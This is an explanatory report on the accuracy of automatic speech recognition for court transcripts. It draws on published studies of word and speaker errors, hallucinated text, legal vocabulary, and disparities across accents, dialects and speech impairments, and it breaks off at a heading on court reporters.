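The recording industry argues that better audio removes much of the error. Tony Douglass, head of the recording company For The Record, said in ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* (2024) that courts can make "massive strides" in recognition quality by improving their audio. He sells the equipment, but evidence from the Irish Courts Service supports him. The service found poor audio a far bigger obstacle than regional accents, and has a separate project to improve the sound in its courtrooms.

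Research on American radio gives some idea of how much sound quality affects error rates. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares machine transcripts with human ones for a sample of 600 recordings. The word error rate was 7.30 per cent on clips with poor sound and 4.65 per cent on the others. If sound quality was the only difference, good audio would have prevented about a third of the errors in the poor clips. The benefit could well be larger in a courtroom, where people turn away from microphones and sit at different distances from them.

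However, a variant of Whisper made errors in around 10 per cent of the text even on Harrington and colleagues' quiet-room recordings of young men. In March, its error rate had averaged 6.67 per cent on the leaderboard's short clips. The difference is presumably because the men were chatting freely in regional accents.

*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a word error rate of 32.4 per cent on police body-camera audio with background noise, interruptions and people moving around. The test covered only 484 words, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 28 to 37 per cent. Noise-reduction software made the transcripts worse, and only evening out the loudness gave better results. A court may therefore be unable to repair a bad recording afterwards, and money for audio is probably better spent on microphones.

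Harrington and colleagues also list emotional speech among the known causes of error. Kristin Anderson, then president of the National Court Reporters Association, told ABA Journal that people in court are often emotional and speak fast because they are anxious to tell their stories. None of the four legal tests includes a separate error rate for distressed witnesses, and the UK hearings had no witnesses. So there is little evidence of how accurately speech recognition transcribes some of the testimony where accuracy matters most, such as a victim's account of an assault.

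The same is true of interpreted testimony, in which a witness answers in one language and an interpreter repeats the answer in another, sometimes before the witness has finished. Software set to transcribe English may turn the original answer into unrelated English words, and it also has to separate the interpreter's voice from the witness's. The Indian hearings posed a different problem, because the speakers themselves switched between English and Hindi.

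### Telling speakers apart

Software for speaker attribution typically cuts a recording into short stretches, turns the voice in each one into a vector, and groups similar vectors together as one person. Researchers usually score the result by time:

diarisation error rate = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech time

A false alarm is audio that the software marks as speech when it contains none. Speaker confusion is speech that the software detects but assigns to the wrong person.

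Noise makes it harder for software to work out who spoke when, a task called diarisation. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) examines city council meetings, which are fairly similar to court hearings because several people take turns speaking in a large room. The diarisation error rate was 6.8 per cent or less in most cities, but 17 to 22 per cent in one city's noisier subcommittee recordings.

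The number of speakers can matter even more. Some systems that label speakers live have a fixed number of slots, and the NVIDIA system that Menon and colleagues tested has four. When a fifth person speaks, the system reuses a slot that someone else has left. On a company's earnings call with 13 speakers, it put five people in the same slot. Across 1,418 recordings, it attributed 4 per cent of speech time to the wrong speaker when there were four speakers or fewer, and 25 per cent when there were more. It missed about the same share of speech in both cases, so the transcript could look complete while merging several people into one.

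A judge, two lawyers and a witness fill the NVIDIA system's four speaker slots, so a second witness exceeds its limit. The Indian hearings had between 5 and 23 speakers, and the system detected four in every one.

Menon and colleagues address this problem with a program that keeps a record of each voice it has encountered and compares new speech with those records. They tested its effect on the transcripts with a score that compares all the words attributed to each person with what that person said in the reference transcript. A correctly recognised word attributed to the wrong speaker usually counts as two errors, because it is missing from one speaker's words and extra in another's.

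| Speaker labelling on the Indian hearings | Words under the wrong speaker | Error rate including speaker errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people in advance | 0.9% | 15.9% |
| NVIDIA's four-speaker system | 40.1% | 82.7% |
| The same system with the remedy | 5.1% | 24.4% |
| DiariZen, which processes the whole recording afterwards | 11.1% | 35.6% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers tested their own method on only four hearings, with one person marking the speakers in each. On the hearing with five speakers, the method increased the diarisation error rate from 25.3 to 30.0 per cent. It also gives a new person a label only after 15 seconds of speech or more than ten separate stretches, so someone who speaks once and briefly can stay under another person's label. Even 5.1 per cent would put about 2,550 words of a 50,000-word day under the wrong name.

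Most certified transcripts don't have to be produced in real time, so a court can use software such as DiariZen that analyses the whole recording at once. DiariZen did worse than the remedy on these hearings but much better on a collection of earnings calls. A court can't tell from general tests which of the two will work better on its own recordings.

Overlapping speech is another difficulty, and it is common in court because lawyers object while a witness is still answering. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) reports how often current systems detect it. On clean recordings of meetings, the best systems detected about 80 per cent of the overlapping speech. One version of DiariZen fell from 78.5 per cent on clean recordings to 53.0 per cent on noisy ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize detected only 0.1 per cent even on the clean recordings. After detecting an overlap,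 the software still has to work out both people's words.

Recording each microphone on its own channel should help with both problems. The judge's channel then carries mainly the judge's voice, so the software has fewer voices to separate. Witnesses who use the same microphone one after another still share a channel, but a clerk's note of when each was sworn in would distinguish them.

### Legal terms and names

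General-purpose software makes predictable mistakes with legal language. Barristers in British courts pronounce "my lady" roughly as "mee-lady", which Amazon's service transcribed as "melody". It also transcribed "financial order" as "five natural". Developers can reduce such errors by further training the language model on legal text, which makes "my lady" more probable than "melody" in a sentence addressed to a judge. They can also give the software a list of words and phrases to favour.

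Saadany and colleagues tried training Amazon's service on legal text and giving it a list of common legal phrases. Training it on the written judgments of 43 cases left the average error rate almost unchanged, at 12.4 per cent compared with 12.3 before. Adding transcripts of about 81 hours of hearings reduced it to 11.6 per cent. The transcripts may have helped because lawyers don't talk the way judges write. The list of phrases left the average at 11.6 per cent and increased the processing time for the 12 hours of audio from 77 to 132 minutes.

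The total reduction was 0.7 percentage points, or about 350 fewer errors in a 50,000-word day that would otherwise have had 6,150. The researchers describe an improvement of around 9 per cent, which matches the relative fall in Amazon's error rate in the first case, from 8.7 to 7.9 per cent. The relative fall in the average error rate over both cases was only about 6 per cent.

Adaptation had a bigger effect on some of the words that matter to lawyers:

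| Correctly transcribed | Amazon | Amazon, adapted with phrase list | Whisper, not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' titles and names | 66% | 84% | 77% |
| Legal provisions, such as "rule 3.17" | 88% | 97% | 95% |
| Case names | 69% | 71% | 85% |
| Court names | 98% | 93% | 100% |

The adapted system did best on judges and provisions, which come up often in the same court. It barely improved on case names, where Whisper was well ahead without any adaptation, and it got worse on court names. So a buyer can't assume that a "legal" model is more accurate than a good general one. The test is from 2022, and current general systems may recognize much of the vocabulary that Amazon's lacked.

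Trial courts have a harder problem with names, because the witnesses, streets and companies change with every case. Training on past hearings won't supply the new names. The software can also get a name wrong even when it is in its vocabulary. In Harrington and colleagues' recordings, it got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It transcribed "Barnoldswick", a town in Lancashire, as "battles were considered".

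The obvious way to reduce errors in names and technical terms is to give the software a separate word list for each case. *CourtNav* (2026) describes a voice-controlled tool for finding passages in court documents. The tool uses a list of statutes, party names and common legal terms, and asks the user to confirm a command before acting on it. The Irish Courts Service has also considered custom dictionaries. Courts already have most of the material they need in the case file and in recording operators' notes of names and technical terms. Before relying on a list, a court should run the same recording with and without it and count the names in both drafts, because software that favours listed words may also insert them where nobody said them.

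## Errors that change what a witness said

When speech recognition software gets a word wrong, the sentence usually loses its original meaning, according to Harrington and colleagues, who classified every error in their thirteen recordings by hand. In about a quarter of cases, the wrong words also made sense and sounded like what the speaker said, so a checker reading the transcript or listening to the audio would find little sign of a mistake.

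The speakers were men aged 19 to 29 who chatted in pairs about hobbies, daily life and their home towns. The researchers edited out the other person's voice, which left about five minutes of speech from each man. The recordings had none of the overlapping speech, distant microphones or background noise of a courtroom. The researchers ran them through CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper trained to write down everything a speaker utters, including "um" and false starts.

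### Which words go wrong

Substitutions made up 59 per cent of the errors, deletions 37 per cent and insertions 4 per cent. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers. Function words are grammatical words such as "he", "the" and "of".

| Error | Content words | Function words | Fillers, false starts and words like "yeah" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 48.7% | 41.4% | 9.9% |
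| Deletions | 23.8% | 55.6% | 20.6% |

Pronouns were affected most, accounting for 17.3 per cent of substitutions and 27.2 per cent of deletions, or about one error in five overall. In casual speech a pronoun often shrinks to a single unstressed vowel, which is hard for the software to recognise. Many pronoun errors were in passages so garbled that any reader would notice ("he's getting towards his thirties" became "it's going to all just us that"). But in 17 places the software replaced one pronoun with another and transcribed the words around it correctly.

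Nouns made up 13.7 per cent of substitutions and verbs 13.1 per cent, and only 7.5 per cent of these kept the original meaning. Place names, religious terms and other proper nouns made up another 7.4 per cent. Even the best of the thirteen transcripts, with 34 errors, had two place names wrong.

About 30 per cent of deletions came where a speaker hesitated, repeated himself or broke off. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) looked at these moments in the same recordings. The software got 93 per cent of "um"s and "uh"s right, but only 30 to 56 per cent of the places where a speaker repeated a word or cut one short. Those places matter more to a court than the "um"s, because a witness who starts one word and switches to another may be changing an answer.

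Most insertions were function words, often completing a phrase, as when "for long time" became "for a long time". Insertions were usually harmless, though one changed "York" to "New York".

### How often the meaning survives

For each substitution, Harrington and colleagues judged whether the sentence kept its meaning, whether the new text made sense in context, and how much it sounded like the original. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

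| Result of the substitution | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | 11.5% | 90 |
| Meaning lost, and the text makes no sense | 48% | 380 |
| Meaning lost, but the text makes sense | 40% | 320 |

A careful reader will check the audio if "You support Leicester" is transcribed as "You sport less time", which makes no sense. The reader has little reason to check when "When's he coming?" becomes "When did you come in?", because the wrong sentence is also plausible. About 320 substitutions lost the original meaning but still made sense, and about 210 of those also sounded like the original. Those 210 or so made up 26.5 per cent of all substitutions.

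One man accounts for almost 400 of the 1,341 errors. Nine of the thirteen speakers had between 50 and 80 errors each. If the same proportions hold for them, five minutes of speech from a typical speaker contains roughly 8 to 12 substitutions that change the meaning but read well and sound right.

Not all of those would matter in a case. The researchers judged whether each substitution lost the meaning, call that judgement fairly subjective, and point out that a lost meaning isn't always an important one. They didn't grade deletions and insertions this way. CrisperWhisper's developers have since released a second version, and the leading systems make fewer errors. It is unclear whether their remaining errors are easier or harder to spot. A better language model could well produce wrong words that fit the sentence better.

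### Speech that nobody can make out

When a typist writes "inaudible", later readers know that the witness said something more, and they can check the recording or ask the people who were there.

Careful listeners often have to mark speech as inaudible when the audio is difficult. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check clips of company earnings calls, chosen because speech recognition systems disagreed about them. The final checker marked 14 per cent of the clips as inaudible, even though the team had already removed every clip labelled inaudible in the original collection.

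CrisperWhisper didn't mark any of the 69 unintelligible passages in Harrington and colleagues' recordings as unintelligible. It supplied words for 57 of them, and some of those words may be right, but nobody can tell which from the recordings. In a constructed example, a witness says "I", mumbles a verb and then says "him". A typist writes "I [inaudible] him", which shows that the verb is missing. If the software prints "I hit him", the transcript contains an admission the witness may not have made.

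Skipped speech can be just as misleading, especially at the end of an answer. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems. Two from AssemblyAI cut off the last three or more words in 4 of 16 whispered recordings, and nothing in the text showed it. If a witness said "I signed it because he threatened me", losing the last three words would leave a sentence that looks unfinished, but losing four would leave "I signed it", which reads as a complete answer and omits the threat.

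### Invented text

Software can also produce words when nobody is speaking, which researchers call hallucination. If a recording contains no speech, Whisper's output depends almost entirely on which words were common in its training material.

For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran a large version of Whisper on 301,317 audio files without speech, including animal sounds, machinery, hiss and silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3 per cent of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35 per cent of these outputs, and others credited the subtitle makers. The researchers attributed this to Whisper's training on captioned videos.

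Hearings contain plenty of silence, such as when a judge reads a document. The same researchers took short clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected invented or endlessly repeated text in 0.3 per cent of clips with one second of added sound and in 44.5 per cent of clips with 30 seconds.

### The 2024 audit of Whisper

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of invented text in transcripts of real speech. It used recorded interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and again in May 2023. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so they looked for clips where the two outputs disagreed and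 at least one was longer than the real speech, then checked those by hand.

Whisper was confirmed to have invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. That is probably an undercount, because the method misses anything Whisper invented identically both times it transcribed a clip. The clips averaged ten seconds, so at this rate the transcript of an hour of audio would contain about five inventions.

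The researchers judged 38 per cent of the passages Whisper invented to be harmful. Of all the invented passages, 19 per cent contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes; 13 per cent contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions; and 8 per cent imitated a video presenter or gave a website address. In one clip, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people".

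Transcripts contained invented text for 1.7 per cent of clips from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2 per cent of clips from other speakers. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, since 41 per cent of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15 per cent for the others. Long pauses by a frightened or elderly witness could also lead to invented text, although the audit didn't test this.

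Whisper improved quickly. In December 2023 it still invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips, and a random sample of 250 clips revealed one new case. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the 187 clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test of the competitors because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed. A fair comparison would also have included clips on which the others were likely to fail.

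Tests on sentence-length clips also understate the errors a user sees in a whole recording. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts of 4 of 16 complete interviews. In one, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much."

### What newer systems do

Later tests found that software from developers other than OpenAI also invents text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four recent systems from other developers produced words for 25 to 36 per cent of files that contained only noise. The paper's own system did so for 4.5 per cent. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) reports that systems built on large language models also sometimes translate speech instead of transcribing it, or carry out a spoken instruction instead of writing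 it down. Either failure could cause trouble in a hearing with an interpreter.

On ordinary speech, though, invented text now seems to be very rare. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports it in 0.014 per cent of English test samples, about one in 7,000, for each of four recent models. The four rates are probably identical because each model invented text in only a few samples, but even several times that rate would be far below Whisper's in 2023. When speakers mixed languages, the rates were over twenty times higher, at 0.3 to 0.4 per cent.

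On difficult speech, all seven systems tested in *HALAS* invented text, from 21 per cent of clips for CrisperWhisper to 44 per cent for an older version of Whisper. Barański and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest clips, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The invented words are more worrying for a court than the rates, because "yes", "yeah" and "okay" were among the most common, and a "yes" after a lawyer's question is evidence. Automatic detection is not yet much help. The best detector the researchers tried on one version of Whisper missed about four in ten clips with invented text, and nearly half of the clips it flagged had none.

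*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) included Supreme Court recordings in its tests of speech recognition and used a language model to classify the errors. The language model judged that Whisper large-v3 had invented text in 15.4 per cent of the court clips, compared with 0.3 per cent of audiobook clips. The court figure is probably too high, because the language model compared two texts without hearing the audio and could mistake a badly misheard phrase for an invented one. In one legal example, a smaller Whisper model transcribed a reference to paragraph 38 on page 355 as "How much is the tail?".

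Some systems invent text far more often than others. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports a test on dentists' dictation in which an older version of Whisper invented text in 57 outputs (28.5 per cent), while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o Transcribe and most of the other products invented none. Training also helps. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) trained their model partly on recordings of pure noise paired with empty transcripts, so that it learned to output nothing for noise. On the clips that had caused trouble in the Whisper audit, it produced no harmful inventions, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten. Such differences between systems probably help to explain why Harrington and colleagues found just one comparable error, the fifteen-word utterance printed twice. A court that uses a different version of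 Whisper can't assume it would see so few.

### Filtering out silence

The usual remedy for invented text is a separate program that detects speech and removes everything else before transcription. In 2025 experiments by Barański and colleagues, one such program, Silero, cut the share of clips with detected invented text from 21.3 to 0.2 per cent.

A filter meant to remove silence can also remove quiet speech. Mansoor and colleagues ran a self-hosted Whisper on ten recordings without speech. It produced text for six of them, and for none once a filter called Silero removed the silence. On whispered English, adding Silero raised the word error rate from 10.1 to 51.4 per cent, nearly all of it missing words. With another filter, TEN, the error rate on whispered speech was 10.7 per cent, but Whisper still produced text for two of the ten recordings without speech. The whispered set had only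 16 recordings of one person, but Silero also did much worse than TEN on 107 other speakers. The loss in court should be smaller, because a soft-spoken witness's vocal cords still vibrate, while a whisperer's do not.

A court can check both risks at little cost by running two recordings through the complete product. The first is of its own empty courtroom, so any word in the output is invented. The second is of someone speaking very quietly from the witness box.

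### Seven errors that could alter a finding of fact

The table gives one example of each type. The words come from Harrington and colleagues' recordings, except in the two rows marked as constructed. All the legal consequences are constructed.

| Type | Spoken | Draft transcript | Possible effect on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I did look at that" | "I didn't look at that" | A manager who read a safety warning appears to have ignored it |
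| Pronoun | "both of us" | "both of you" | A defendant's admission that he was present disappears |
| Name | "Bradford" | "Brazil" | A sound alibi appears to conflict with phone records |
| Number (constructed) | "fifteen metres" | "fifty metres" | An eyewitness seems too far away to have recognised a face |
| Tense | "I didn't know that" | "I don't know that" | A denial of knowledge at the time of a contract becomes a statement about today |
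| Tidied grammar | "I were like- just messing about" | "I don't like just messing about" | A witness who admitted horseplay before an accident appears to disapprove of it |
| Wrong speaker (constructed) | "I was driving", from one of two brothers | The same words under the other brother's name | The court puts the wrong man at the wheel |

Tidying a speaker's grammar often leaves the meaning intact. But in the example above, the speaker used a dialect form and then broke off, and the software produced a more conventional sentence with a different meaning.

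Some products can also be set to tidy speech. Google's Gemini transcription and ElevenLabs' Scribe transcribe every word by default, but each has a setting that removes fillers, repetitions and self-corrections. If a witness says "He hit me, no, he pushed me" (a constructed example), such a setting could leave only "He pushed me", and the cross-examiner would lose the first version.

A clean-up setting can make a product look more accurate. Mansoor and colleagues had one person read prepared messages aloud, with some slips and repetitions. Gemini's clean-up setting lowered the word error rate from 6.9 to 3.9 per cent when the output was compared with the script. When it was compared with what the reader actually said, the rate was 4.6 per cent with the setting and 3.7 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A court that needs a verbatim transcript should ask which setting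 a vendor used for its accuracy figure, and whether the reference transcript included the speaker's corrections.

Wrong speaker labels are a particular danger in cross-examination, much of which consists of short answers like "yes", "no" and "I did". *Decoding disparities* tested Amazon's general transcription service on conversations between nurses and patients at home. The word error rate was 86 per cent for utterances of fewer than five words and 37 per cent for those of more than eleven. The main reason was that the software put correctly recognised words under the wrong person, often when people spoke quickly or over each other.

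## Testing whether errors fall more on some speakers

Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others, and a low average error rate can hide the difference. The best evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak to some degree and that differs from standard English in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. In a 2026 comparison of nine models, every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers, although the gap between Black and white speakers ranged from under 1 percentage point to 15.

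### The 2020 study of five commercial systems

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers came from Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The researchers cut out clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio.

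The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Microsoft's software was the most accurate (27 and 15 per cent) and Apple's the least (45 and 23 per cent), but every company's software had nearly double the error rate for Black speakers. The rate was higher for Black men, at 41 per cent, than for Black women, at 30 per cent. If a transcript with a word error rate above 50 per cent is considered useless, 23 per cent of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6 per cent of the white speakers' clips produced useless transcripts.

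Not all Black speakers had high error rates. In Rochester the median was 20 per cent, close to Sacramento's 18, while in Princeville it was 38. To find out why, a linguist counted the features of African American English in 150 clips and divided the count by the number of words:

dialect density = number of dialect features / number of words

One Princeville speaker said "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". That sentence has five dialect features in 13 words, such as "done changed" and the missing "s" on "name", which gives a density of 0.38 features per word. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville and 0.047 in Rochester, and the software tended to make more errors on clips with a higher density. Errors therefore seem to depend more on how a person speaks than on the person's race.

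### Sound or grammar

Koenecke and colleagues checked whether the software failed because it lacked words the speakers used, handled their grammar poorly, or misrecognized their pronunciation.

Vocabulary made almost no difference. The vocabulary of Google's system, for example, included at least 98.7 per cent of the words Black speakers used and at least 98.6 per cent of the words white speakers used.

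For grammar, the researchers used a measure called perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that a language model considers reasonable at each point in a sentence. For a transcript of N words x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), summed from i = 2 to N

where P is the probability the model gives to each word after the words before it. A low perplexity means that the words were easy to predict. The companies' own language models were secret, so the researchers used three public ones. All three found the Black speakers' words easier to predict on average. With GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers.

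The remaining possible explanation was pronunciation. The researchers found 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a". Averaged over the five systems, the error rate on these phrases was about 19 per cent for the Black speakers and 10 per cent for the white speakers. Since the words were identical, neither vocabulary nor grammar could explain the difference. The researchers concluded that the companies had probably used too little speech from Black people to train the part of the software that handles sound.

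This argument is convincing but has two weak points. First, even when the two groups said the same words, some of the gap may come from equipment or region, because the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004 and the groups lived in different parts of the country. Second, the average perplexity hides some trouble with grammar. African American English allows a speaker to leave out "is" or "are", and GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". The Black speakers' average was low at least partly because they used fewer different words.

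*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) has since tested this directly, on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. It compared the missing "is" or "are" with a feature of pronunciation, the dropped consonant at the end of words like "test" ("tes'"). Across five models, the missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the dropped consonant did, and the dropped consonant mostly affected its own word. When a speaker did both, the two effects added up, with no sign that either made the other worse. Grammar therefore seems to matter more than the 2020 study suggested. More than a third of the utterances come from 1960s recordings, though, so the effects may differ in size for today's witnesses.

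### Black and white speakers in 2026

Error rates have fallen a long way since 2020, but the gap hasn't closed. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine models that anyone can download. To compare error rates by ethnicity, they used Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,000 short recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. The table shows five of the models, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

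| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 large (an older design) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Qwen3 has the least fair ratio of the five models, making three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, while Whisper's error rates are nearly equal. But a Black witness would still be better off with Qwen3, which would make about 21 errors on a 250-word page, compared with about 26 for Whisper. A court that chose the model with the smallest gap would get worse transcripts for both groups, especially white speakers. The gap still matters when two witnesses contradict each other, because the errors may make one of them look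 less coherent. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate along with the relative gap, which seems right.

The choice of measure also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. The newest models pass the sound to a large language model, which has learned mostly from standard written English and so might make more errors with other dialects. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that this design doesn't widen racial gaps. They base this on the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates, and for Whisper the group with the lowest rate was Asian speakers. Between Black and white speakers, the gap is 3.4 to 8 points for the five newest models, compared with 0.8 for Whisper large-v3. The language model could explain the larger gaps, but so could differences in training data.

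On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v3 made nearly three times as many errors for white speakers as for Asian speakers (9.4 and 3.3 per cent), a gap that is hard to attribute to accent. Qwen3 made more than twice as many errors for men as for women on Fair-Speech, but the same number for both on Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Something other than speech, such as the phones people used, may differ between the groups. The exact size of a gap on one collection of recordings is therefore a poor predictor of the gap in a courtroom.

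There is much less evidence on current commercial products. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports a test of two voice assistants, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, which answered spoken questions. OpenAI's model got 6.2 per cent of answers wrong when the speaker had a General American accent and 11.9 per cent wrong when the speaker had a Mandarin accent. Google's got 5.4 and 10.2 per cent wrong. Answering a question is a different task from transcribing it, so these results only suggest that commercial models have accent gaps in transcription too. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, had 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft transcribe American street names, the kind of short answer a witness might give when asked for an address. The speakers came from varied language backgrounds, and the models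 got 44 per cent of the names wrong on average.

### Accents and regional dialects

Koenecke and colleagues couldn't fully separate race from region. A University of Washington project avoided this problem by recording people of several ethnic groups in the same part of the country, including members of the Yakama, a Native American nation in Washington State. In the summer of 2022, Scott ran recordings of 16 of these speakers through four commercial systems. *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors* (Scott, 2023) reports the results, and *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents them in shorter form.

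| System (2022) | White | Black | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

The choice of system made more difference than the speaker's group. Amazon's system transcribed every group more accurately than any of the other three transcribed white speakers. (Scott worked for Amazon at the time, but not on this product.) IBM's system was equally accurate for Black and white speakers but did very badly with Mexican Americans.

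The figures warrant some caution. Each group in the thesis had only three to five speakers, and the later paper gives four. Most of the recordings are of people reading single words in the phrase "write ___ today", which gives the software no context for identifying the word. According to Scott, the Black and white speakers read one list of words and the Mexican American and Yakama speakers another, so harder words may explain some of the difference between those pairs of groups. Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps to pronunciation, especially of a few vowels, but the pronunciation features they singled out coincided with at most 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's software made for Black speakers. Earlier research by Wassink's team, which tested Microsoft's software on much the same recordings, is better evidence for the role of pronunciation. It attributed at least 20 per cent of errors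 to dialect features.

The British evidence shows that two groups can have similar error totals but very different kinds of errors. Harrington and colleagues built on a smaller experiment that used mock police interviews to compare two speakers from West Yorkshire with two speakers of standard southern English on software from Amazon, Google and Rev. In clean audio, the three systems made 179 errors for the southerners and 210 for the Yorkshiremen, and with so few speakers the difference in error rates wasn't statistically significant. But the southerners' errors were mostly missing words, often "um" or short grammatical words, while the Yorkshiremen's were mostly wrong words (128, compared with 77 for the southerners). Amazon's software turned "muddy" into "moody" and "haircut" into "airport", both of which fit how the words sound in a Yorkshire accent.

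Research on Newcastle English (summarised by Mojarad and Tang, and by Harrington and colleagues) also traced most errors to pronunciation and others to local words and grammar. These features explained the errors better than the speaker's age or gender did. Errors in grammar can change the legal meaning of testimony. For example, some Newcastle speakers say "yous" to address more than one person. If a witness says "I told yous to leave" (a constructed example) and the software writes "you", the transcript won't show whether the witness spoke to one person or several.

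Indian accents matter to many courts, including those in Kerala, where the law now requires software for taking down testimony. On Common Voice recordings, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0 per cent for Indian accents and 7.5 per cent for American ones. The smaller Whisper medium did better with Indian accents, at 13.2 per cent. About half of the large model's errors were added words, many of them in repeated phrases. The large model also turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Qwen3 did much better, with error rates of 7.8 per cent for Indian accents and 5.8 per cent for American ones.

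Even Qwen3's small gap between accents grew when Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise. Its error rate rose to 11.3 per cent for Indian accents but stayed around 4 per cent for Canadian accents. Pauses affected a small version of Whisper even more. When the researchers inserted a silence a quarter as long as the clip, its error rate more than quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. A supplier's figures for clean recordings may therefore understate the gap in a noisy courtroom with long pauses.

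In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer speech recognition systems have narrowed the gap in error rates between accents. They used 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. These gaps are larger than a typical one because they use the worst accent in each set. Over the four years, the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it has widened again with the most recent systems.

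Newer systems were sometimes far worse than older ones for particular accents. For people whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, the error rate on one test set was 65 points higher with a later system from Meta than with a version of Whisper. Meta had designed its system to cover as many languages as possible. Most of these comparisons are between different developers' systems, so they are better evidence about changing supplier than about updating a product. Metzger and colleagues think developers miss such setbacks because they rarely test for them. Only 12 of the 61 tests that the developers reported took any account of accents.

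### Speech impairments

There is little data on speakers with speech impairments, and none of it comes from courts. The 2024 audit of Whisper found invented text somewhat more often in clips from people with aphasia than in those from other speakers.

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the example of aphasia to argue for better audits, designed with the people they concern. It can be difficult to decide what counts as a correct transcript. Someone with aphasia may repeat a word several times before finding the next one, so a court that wants a verbatim record should score transcripts of these speakers against a reference transcript that keeps the repetitions. The same applies to people who stammer.

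### How accurate court reporters are

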